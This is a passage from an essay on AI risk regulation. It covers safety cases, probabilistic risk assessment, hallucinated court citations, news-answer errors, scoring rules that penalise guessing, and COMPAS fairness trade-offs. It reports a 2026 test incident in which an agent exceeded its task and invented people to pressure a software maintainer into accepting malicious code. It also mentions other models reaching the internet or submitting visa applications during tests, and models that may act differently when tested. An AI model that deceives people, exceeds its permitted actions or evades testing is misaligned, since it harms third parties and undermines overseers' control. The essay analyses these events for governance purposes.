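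A sceptic could reply that this only shows how strange it is to regulate by such estimates, which are guesses. A rule that kept useful models off the market because of them would also do harm, perhaps including deaths that better medicine would have prevented. That is an argument about how much risk to tolerate for how much benefit, much like the British argument over train protection.

The evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities is also incomplete. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failure on the test does not rule one out, because the model might succeed with a better prompt or tool. Robinson also worries that models behave differently when they detect a test, which would make such failures even weaker evidence. For more capable models, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that safeguards would prevent misuse, or that the model would not use its dangerous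 capabilities. They acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to give reliable assurance about such systems.

### From a deceptive email to a failed water supply

Researchers have also adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's other main tool, for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method and a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. It lists several reasons why the nuclear version will not work unchanged. Unlike a power station, a neural network cannot be divided into components with known failure rates, and retraining can change how it behaves. There are also few past accidents to count. Assessors therefore estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and record their reasons for each estimate.

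Assessors look for hazards under four headings: the model's capabilities, its domain knowledge, what it has access to (affordances), and where harm could occur (impact domains). For example, under knowledge of human psychology, an assessor might enter *spear-phishing*, an item from a standard catalogue of hacking techniques that means sending a deceptive message written for one particular person.

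Suppose the assessor examines how that hazard could leave a city without water. She asks what the model could do if its grasp of psychology were as good as it could plausibly get and nothing else about it changed. She considers harm from the model's mistakes and harm from it doing its job too well, such as writing a message that fools an experienced engineer. Then she traces the steps from that message to the city losing its water and makes an estimate for each one. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

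| Step | Estimate | What the estimate would rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model in a serious attempt on a water company | 10 times a year | Some police and company records, but mostly judgement about what criminals will do |
| An employee gives away a password | 1 in 10 | Experiments on staff who have agreed to take part |
| The intruder gets from the office network to the pumps | 1 in 100 | Authorised break-in tests at a few companies, and judgement about the rest |
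| The failure kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | 1 in 100 | Almost entirely judgement |

Multiplying the four estimates gives 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years. But each estimate stands for a range. If every range covers a factor of ten, each estimate could be about three times too high or too low, and their product could be a hundred times too high or too low. Even if every range is right, the true rate could be anything from once in a century to once in a million years. Only the estimate for the password step is based largely on measurement, and that measurement would be out of date once a more persuasive model appeared.

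The assessor must also subtract the attacks that would have happened without the model, since criminals were already writing deceptive emails. Researchers can estimate the model's contribution by giving it to one group of people and giving another group only ordinary tools. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the model is often the wrong place to intervene, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. They would rather strengthen email filters and the water company's own defences, which would reduce the later figures in the table and leave the first unchanged. Probabilistic risk assessment allows for this, and the table may even help by showing where a defence would reduce the risk most.

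A harder problem with multiplying the probabilities is that blocking one route to harm can lead to an attempt at another. In the event tree for a power cut, a generator that starts does not make some other failure more likely. But a human attacker who finds a door locked tries a window, and an AI agent may do the same. Wisakanto and colleagues recognise that an AI system can find and exploit failure modes that nobody knew about. They therefore cover many hazards roughly instead of a few precisely, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

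That is a sensible choice for deciding which risks deserve attention first, but a poor way to show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 10 million. Harold Lewis's group reached a similar conclusion about the Reactor Safety Study, even though it could examine real failure rates for pumps and valves. Assessors of frontier models have no comparable failure rates to examine.

### Safety engineers object

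Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who have spent their careers on aircraft, trains and reactors. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, favour structured safety arguments and have developed a method for writing them. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they worry that AI developers define the system too narrowly. A model's safety depends on the tools, users and organisations around it, so a safety argument that covers only the model may omit the cause of an eventual failure. They also find that developers have said too little about which risks are tolerable.

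Their deepest objection is that nobody has a theory of how a large neural network will behave in situations that testers have not tried. An engineer, by contrast, can test a bridge under a few loads and infer how it will behave under others, because she understands steel. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that critical systems need confidence several orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that everyday methods cannot provide it.

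Buhl and colleagues concede much of this. They call the methods early-stage and report criticism that safety cases in other industries can give false assurance. They answer that developers already make these decisions, usually on arguments they have not written down, and that a written case at least lets an outsider find the weak step. This is persuasive as long as somebody is willing to accept that a case has failed. If the developer bears the burden of proof and nobody knows how to meet it for a very capable model, the company should not release that model. If the company released it anyway, writing the case would not have made the model safer and might have won the company trust it had not earned.

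Heidy Khlaaf, the safety specialist who criticised the weakening of nuclear rules in *Fission for Algorithms*, argued in a 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits that AI companies use "safety" to mean that a model follows its makers' intentions or values. Safety engineers use the word to mean that a system's failures do not hurt people or their surroundings. A model that is polite and follows instructions can still give a nurse the wrong dose. If a company tests whether its model follows instructions and then announces that it is safe, a hospital may wrongly believe that the model has been tested for errors that could harm patients.

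She took this further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written with Sarah Myers West. They argue that society has already accepted risk thresholds for nuclear and defence systems, and that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have set these aside. They say talk of an arms race and of speculative threats to human existence has helped technologists win acceptance for weaker standards, particularly in military uses, without any democratic decision about how much harm to life is acceptable.

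Khlaaf and West's charge fits some of the evidence better than the rest. SB 53 lets AI companies set their own capability thresholds, while no nuclear regulator would let a company decide how strong a pressure vessel must be. But the limit that Buhl and colleagues sketch is stricter than many nuclear limits, and they take their definition of a safety case from British defence practice. Because that limit appears in a research paper and isn't binding, Khlaaf and West could fairly answer that it doesn't protect anyone.

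Khlaaf proposes assessing an AI system for a defined use in defined conditions, as railway engineers do. That seems right for a system used in a hospital or a missile battery. It does less to address deliberate misuse, because a criminal has no reason to stay within the conditions for which the developer assessed the model. It also may not cover a model that moves outside those conditions on its own.

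### The test incident of July 2026

A model did roughly that in Britain in July 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and, as testers often do, switched off some of the developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations.

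In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it seems to have done so to complete the task. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

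AISI cautions that some runs had a faulty setup that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though other agents misbehaved without being misled in this way. AISI also notes that it is unclear when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, and that the public cannot buy the models in the form AISI tested.

Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs, about one in five of the 43 in which AISI used it. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so this share can't be treated as a failure rate.

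Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests by an outside partner. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to it. A review that used Claude to read 9.2 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents during their own tests.

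These events look like the railway's signals passed at danger, in which nobody is hurt but something has plainly gone wrong. There seems to be wide agreement that something did go wrong. The platform that hosted the software project confirmed that the agent had broken its terms of service, and AISI declared a security incident. Inventing people to get malicious code past a volunteer is clearly bad behaviour, whatever one thinks about machine minds.

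It is much less clear what kind of catastrophe the event nearly caused. A train that passes a red signal may be a few hundred metres from a collision, and railway engineers have decades of figures on how often passing a red signal leads to one. Nobody knows how many software projects would be tampered with before one led to a catastrophe, or whether tampering is the right precursor to measure. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology can say that ordinary code review worked and more of it is needed, while someone who fears loss of control can point out that the agent kept going for days, that nobody had asked it to deceive, and that a more capable one might have succeeded. Both readings fit the facts. The incident makes it harder to dismiss deceptive agents as pure speculation, but it is little help in judging whether the probability of extinction is 0.1 or 20 per cent.

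This event would probably not have been reportable under either state law, even though so many people recognise it as a failure. AISI found no deaths, injuries or other real-world harm, and the only clause that applies without such harm covers deception of the developer, whereas this agent deceived outsiders. AISI published its findings voluntarily and planned to have them reviewed by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. On British railways, RAIB does not have to rely on goodwill, because it has a legal power to investigate an event that could have become a serious accident in slightly different circumstances. It answers to neither the train company nor the regulator.

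### Auditors without an inspector's powers

The White House has endorsed outside checks but has not made them law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls, and have an independent board committee oversee all three.

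Under the accord, companies should also ensure their models do not hack or otherwise gain unintended access to technical systems. This is a better failure criterion than most in the state laws, because it applies even if nobody is harmed. AISI's incident would have met it easily. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

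The companies have since agreed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They may therefore have auditors a month before they have standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and the board committees only "aim" to meet by the end of January.

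Nuclear inspectors are in a very different position. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long kept at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They work for the government, so the plant's owner cannot replace them with more lenient inspectors. They can go almost anywhere on the site without notice, and they check what they see against published regulations and the terms of the plant's licence. The NRC publishes most of their reports and can fine the owner or close the plant. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down, even though there had been no accident, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

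Under the accord, a company will pay its own auditor and decide what the auditor sees. Wisakanto and colleagues describe this as a general tension in AI audits, since insiders aren't independent and outsiders get little access. The law gives resident inspectors both independence and access. The accord's auditors are more like INPO's review teams, which also lack legal power, but INPO had common standards and visiting experts from rival plants, and it worked alongside a compulsory regulator.

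The US government does have some power to compel AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on their security before allowing them back. The effect was much like that of a shutdown order. But a nuclear plant owner can read the regulations that an inspector will apply, whereas the administration has declined to publish the framework it uses to evaluate new models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy may protect details that would help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the government has a tolerability threshold and, if so, whether it is too strict or too lax.

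Incident reporting may develop faster. In October a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), one of those leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and *jailbreaks* (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions). These events would count even if they injured no one. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so for now a company that fails to report an incident risks little more than the government's disapproval.

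## False statements by chatbots

Chatbots produce false statements every day, whereas AI catastrophes are so rare that regulators have almost nothing to count. Many of these false statements look like agreed failures. For example, people with different values can still agree on whether a court case exists. They agree much less about when an accurate answer is misleading, who should pay for an error, and how many errors are too many.

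### Invented court cases

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited many court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Their client was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. When one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, it answered yes. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" AI researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a *hallucination*.

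Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. A copy from spring 2026 listed 1,352 cases. By 10 October there were 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology firm Vaquill. Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves, but some involve professionals. In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited a precedent that did not exist, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory", according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the report.

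*AI Hallucination Cases* normally counts a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this "a judgment call on my part". The doubt in those cases is about whether AI produced the false material.

The count is a poor measure of how often chatbots invent cases. It leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The rise of about 60 per cent since the spring could reflect wider use of AI, more careless use, or judges now checking for invented cases.

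Agreement weakens when the error is subtler than an invented case. In January 2026 the defendants in a Delaware dispute over legal fees complained that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The opposing lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A clerk can check a quotation by searching the judgment for it, but deciding whether a sentence describes the judgment fairly takes a lawyer, and two competent lawyers may disagree.

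Better tools reduce these errors but do not eliminate them. Some legal research products search real documents before they answer, yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found they still hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. *Handling Hallucinations* also describes a change to one American state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. This is a good safeguard because looking up a case does not depend on how well the AI works.

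### Who pays for a false statement

Courts have generally punished the person who cited an invented case, not the company that built the chatbot. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, for example, a federal judge barred a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. This is easy to justify because lawyers already had a duty to check their citations, but it is harder to say who should pay when the person who relied on the chatbot had no such duty.

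In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for false information from its website chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

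People whom chatbots described falsely have had less success with defamation claims. In 2023 ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. No lawsuit had accused him of this, and Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company. The journalist had not believed the statement, ChatGPT carried warnings that it could be wrong, and Walters had lost no money. He also had not shown that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would.

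The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. In October he sued Google over other false statements.

Nobody in the Walters case claimed the accusation was true. The parties disagreed about whether a false statement is a harm if nobody believes it, and about how much care OpenAI owed Walters, who had never used its product. A court can hardly decide whether a company was careless without some idea of how many errors a careful company would allow. A railway company has to show that it has done enough, and it can compare itself with accepted standards. In this case the burden of proof was on Walters, and there was no accepted error rate for chatbots.

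### What journalists found in news answers

For their study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tried to measure errors in a more everyday use. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Then 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent and at least a minor one in 81 per cent.

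The headline figure combines several kinds of judgement.

| What the journalists judged | Answers with significant problems | Range across broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited sources support the claims? | 31% | 14–51% |
| Are the facts and quotations accurate? | 20% | 8–40% |
| Is there enough context for a non-expert? | 14% | 4–24% |
| Does the answer separate opinion from fact? | 6% | 1–17% |
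| Does it add opinions and attribute them to the broadcaster? | 6% | 2–15% |

If 45 per cent of answers had a significant problem and 20 per cent had a significant problem with accuracy, then about 25 per cent had significant problems only of other kinds. That is more than half of the answers with a significant problem.

Some accuracy failures are indisputable. Weeks after Pope Francis died and Leo XIV succeeded him, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, and Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

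Whether a source supports a claim is also largely a matter of fact, since anyone can open the link and check. It is less clear how much a missing link matters when the claim is true. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while none of the other chatbots tested exceeded 24 per cent. Each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material, and the EBU and BBC think this may have led Gemini to name broadcasters without linking to them. People who ask about the news without such a request may see the problem less often.

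Problems of context are harder to classify. One ChatGPT answer stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Most people would probably call the answer misleading once they knew this. They might not agree with the Dutch reviewers who objected to the word "positive" for steps against climate change because some people consider such steps inadequate or harmful. A reader who thinks cutting emissions is plainly good would see nothing to correct. Disputes over political balance affect even a study of accuracy. Sourcing aside, reviewers found significant problems in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 40 per cent of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

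The differences between broadcasters also suggest that the reviewers did not all apply the same standard. Each set of reviews covered about 120 answers to the same core questions. If the true rate of serious inaccuracy were 20 per cent everywhere, chance would keep nearly all the results between about 12 and 28 per cent, but they ranged from 8 to 40 per cent. Some languages have fewer sources for an assistant to find, which could explain part of the spread, but the EBU and BBC accept that reviewers probably also interpreted the rating scale differently. Railway inspectors would not disagree this much when counting train collisions.

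The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and want regulators to act. They did not score their own journalism by the same criteria, so the study cannot show how much worse the assistants are than a newsroom. The findings are also ageing, since the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own results had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent in six months, and companies have replaced the models since. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

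In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, although AI summaries above the search results did worse. The test covers a narrow kind of error, but it is useful to compare chatbots with what readers might otherwise use because, as with train drivers and cameras, an imperfect system may still be better than the existing one.

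The argument over context remains unsettled even when chatbots successfully debunk false claims. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but still made conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) trace hallucinations to two stages of training.

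In the first stage of training, a model learns patterns from a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so the model must have seen each birthday to know it. The paper's mathematics implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Hallucination is still not inevitable, because a model could answer "I don't know".

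In the second stage, developers refine the model and judge progress largely by standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Guessing can only raise a model's score on such tests. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions and have a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to those 30 and scores 70. The second guesses and gets 6 more right on average, so it scores 76 and ranks higher, although it also makes 24 false statements.

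Their remedy is to take away points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. The examiner chooses a confidence level *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. At 80 per cent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70 per cent it falls to 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, and the model should abstain. This rule would cut the guessing model's score in the example from 76 points to 4, while the honest one would keep its 70.

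The explanation fits some of the evidence on news. The EBU and BBC cite NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, while the rate at which they gave false information nearly doubled. NewsGuard links the change to live web searches, so tests may not be the main cause. Still, a chatbot that answers every question will give more wrong answers.

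Changing the tests may not be enough. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confidence and fluency to hedging. A company that wants to please its customers may therefore have a reason to train for confidence even if every public test penalised guessing.

### A novelist, a nurse and the choice of *t*

Anyone using the scoring rule has to choose *t* by deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with how good a right one is. If a wrong answer is 3 times as bad as a right one is good, *t* is 3/4, and if it is 999 times as bad, *t* is 999/1,000.

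A novelist who asks what colour the trams were in Lisbon in 1925 loses little if the answer is wrong. A plausible guess is more useful to her than no answer, so she might want *t* at 0.2, which makes the penalty for a wrong answer a quarter of a point. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a drug for a small child could kill the child with a wrong answer, whereas "I don't know" only means she has to call the pharmacist, so she might want *t* at 0.999. She might accept a lower *t* in a remote clinic with no pharmacist to call.

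Facts such as how often a wrong dose does lasting damage help with this choice, but people who agree on the facts can still weigh the harm of errors differently from the harm of unanswered questions. Setting *t* is therefore a value judgement, like setting a tolerability threshold or deciding what multiple of a safety device's benefit a railway must spend on it. It is easier than the railway's decision in one way, because the novelist and the nurse can have different thresholds, while all the passengers on a train share the same brakes.

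Kalai and colleagues recognise that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users. They think it is impractical to work out a penalty from the real harms in each case, and would have examiners state a value even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A good model could then adapt to any *t*. This approach is useful because engineers can work on making the model respect a stated threshold, while a hospital or a regulator could choose the threshold. However, the rule treats every wrong answer alike, so a dose that is 1 per cent too high loses as many points as one that is ten times too high.

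Engineers have not finished their task either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a November study of several models, found that 75.3 per cent of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged answers 40.2 per cent, so a nurse who trusted only the unhedged ones would still often be misled. These error rates do not represent everyday use, because some questions deliberately left out information needed to answer them. The study also measured doubts that models expressed unprompted, and models might do better if given a stated confidence threshold. But a regulator could not at present treat a confident tone as evidence of accuracy.

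### A rule for one airline chatbot

A railway-style rule could work well for a chatbot like Air Canada's, which answers customers' questions about one company's fares and refunds. The airline has written rules, so failure is simple to define. An answer fails if it would lead a customer to expect money or a service that the airline's rules do not provide, or to give up something that they do provide.

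Suppose the regulator allowed one such failure in 1,000 answers. By the 3/*p* rule, the airline could show that its chatbot met this limit if it answered a random sample of about 3,000 real questions without error. At five minutes per answer, staff could check the sample in 250 hours. The airline would need to repeat the test after changing the model or the fares. As a fallback, the chatbot could display the relevant rule beside each answer and pass the customer to a person if it found none. The airline would report every case in which a customer lost money by relying on a wrong answer, and would pay the customer back.

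The limit of one failure in 1,000 is still a choice, but people would probably not argue about it for long. An airline that answered a million questions a year would be allowed 1,000 failures. If each cost as much as Moffatt's, the airline could compensate every affected customer for a total of about C$650,000, whereas no payment could compensate people killed in a train crash as fully.

A general assistant has no single rulebook that an examiner could use to check its answers. It also often cannot tell who is asking. The nurse and the novelist, who is writing a hospital scene, might ask about a dose in exactly the same words. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models stated their assumptions or noted the missing context in only 27 of 471 answers to questions that lacked it. A company could apply the nurse's threshold to everyone, but the assistant would then refuse many harmless questions.

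Checking answers also takes a long time. Reviewers for EBU and BBC reported that a single answer could take several hours to verify, so 3,000 answers might take a team of ten most of a year. Users rarely check answers themselves. Reeves (2026) notes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Users' acceptance of unreliable answers is some evidence that they tolerate the errors, but they cannot accept a risk they haven't noticed, or accept one on behalf of the people whom false statements are about, such as Mark Walters.

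A regulator could still write rules for particular kinds of statement by a general assistant. The rules could require any court case it cites to link to a real judgment, and any words in quotation marks to appear on the linked page. A simple program could check both. The quotation rule would matter for news, because 12 per cent of the answers with direct quotations in the EBU and BBC study had significant problems with them. Neither rule would have caught the Delaware lawyer's second brief, which cited real cases and no longer had any quotation marks.

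## Bias in court risk scores and welfare checks

No simple program can check for discrimination the way one can check whether a quotation is real. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong for a court or a city to treat people worse because of their race or nationality. Yet in two well-documented disputes, people who shared that view and looked at the same figures disagreed about whether a system discriminated. One was over a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The other was over a model that Amsterdam built to choose which welfare applications to investigate.

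### The COMPAS score

The company Northpointe, now equivant, sells risk scores called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, the scores draw on 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from records. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret. Each defendant gets a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of committing another crime, which the company labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). In Broward County, Florida, courts used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

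In 2016 ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores with defendants' later arrests. Its reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their main comparison covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

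| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a medium or high score. White defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than Black ones to have had a low score. Some critics thought a medium score should not count as a prediction of crime, but the relative gap was wider when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10. Among people who were not arrested again, 16 per cent of Black defendants and 5 per cent of white ones had scores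 in that range.

Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Among people with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were later arrested. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that ProPublica chose statistics that ignored the groups' different *base rates*, the share of each group that reoffends.

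Both sides calculated correctly, but they judged the score from different positions. A judge who sees the score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the court is to label him dangerous anyway. Each can reasonably ask that race not affect the answer.

### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a score generally cannot satisfy both of them when base rates differ. Her equation can be written as

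FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

- *p* is the base rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags as high-risk.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Northpointe wanted this to be equal across races.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags anyway. ProPublica wanted this to be equal.

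The equation follows from counting the people in a group of *N*. Of these, *pN* reoffend, and the score flags TPR × *pN* of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

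Suppose a score works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people by Northpointe's standard. In each group, it flags 70 per cent of the people who reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged (reoffenders flagged ÷ 0.6) | 583 | 350 |
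| People flagged wrongly | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 20% |

People in group A who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as their counterparts in group B, even though the label indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Group A has more reoffenders, so more of its members are labelled high-risk, including more who do not reoffend. Because group A also has fewer people who do not reoffend, a larger share of them are wrongly labelled.

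To bring group A's false positive rate down to 20 per cent, the score could wrongly flag only 100 of the group's members. If it still caught 350 reoffenders, 78 per cent of group A's flagged members would reoffend, compared with 60 per cent of group B's. A judge would then have reason to take a high score more seriously for a defendant from group A, which Northpointe's standard is meant to prevent. If the PPV stayed at 0.6 instead, the score could correctly flag only 150 people for the 100 it wrongly flagged, and it would miss 350 of the 500 reoffenders. Chouldechova found a similar result in the real data. For Black defendants to have the same false positive rate and PPV as white defendants, COMPAS would have to miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders.

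*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that state a probability. It sets three conditions. Among people given a 30 per cent chance of reoffending, about 30 per cent in each group should reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not reoffend. No scoring method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those exceptions. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing COMPAS with a judge who estimates the risks herself would not remove the conflict.

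Better engineering would still help. If 90 per cent of flagged people reoffended instead of 60 per cent, the false positive rates in the example would fall to 7.8 and 3.3 per cent. Members of Group A who did not reoffend would still be more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the other group, but far fewer people in either group would be affected. Whether that is good enough depends on which matters more, the ratio between the groups or the number of people harmed.

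### Letting the law or the purpose decide

Perhaps nobody needs both standards at once. A legislature could specify which one applies, or a court could infer it from the score's purpose.

A score's purpose rules out some standards. Chouldechova notes that an employer or a university may have good reason, or a legal duty, to select equal proportions of each group, but that it is hard to justify flagging equal proportions as likely criminals. What happens to the people flagged also matters. American federal probation officers use a different score partly to decide who gets help in avoiding further crime, so a wrong flag might bring someone support he didn't need. In Broward County, a wrong flag could help keep an innocent person in jail. The case for ProPublica's standard is therefore stronger there than in a programme that offers help.

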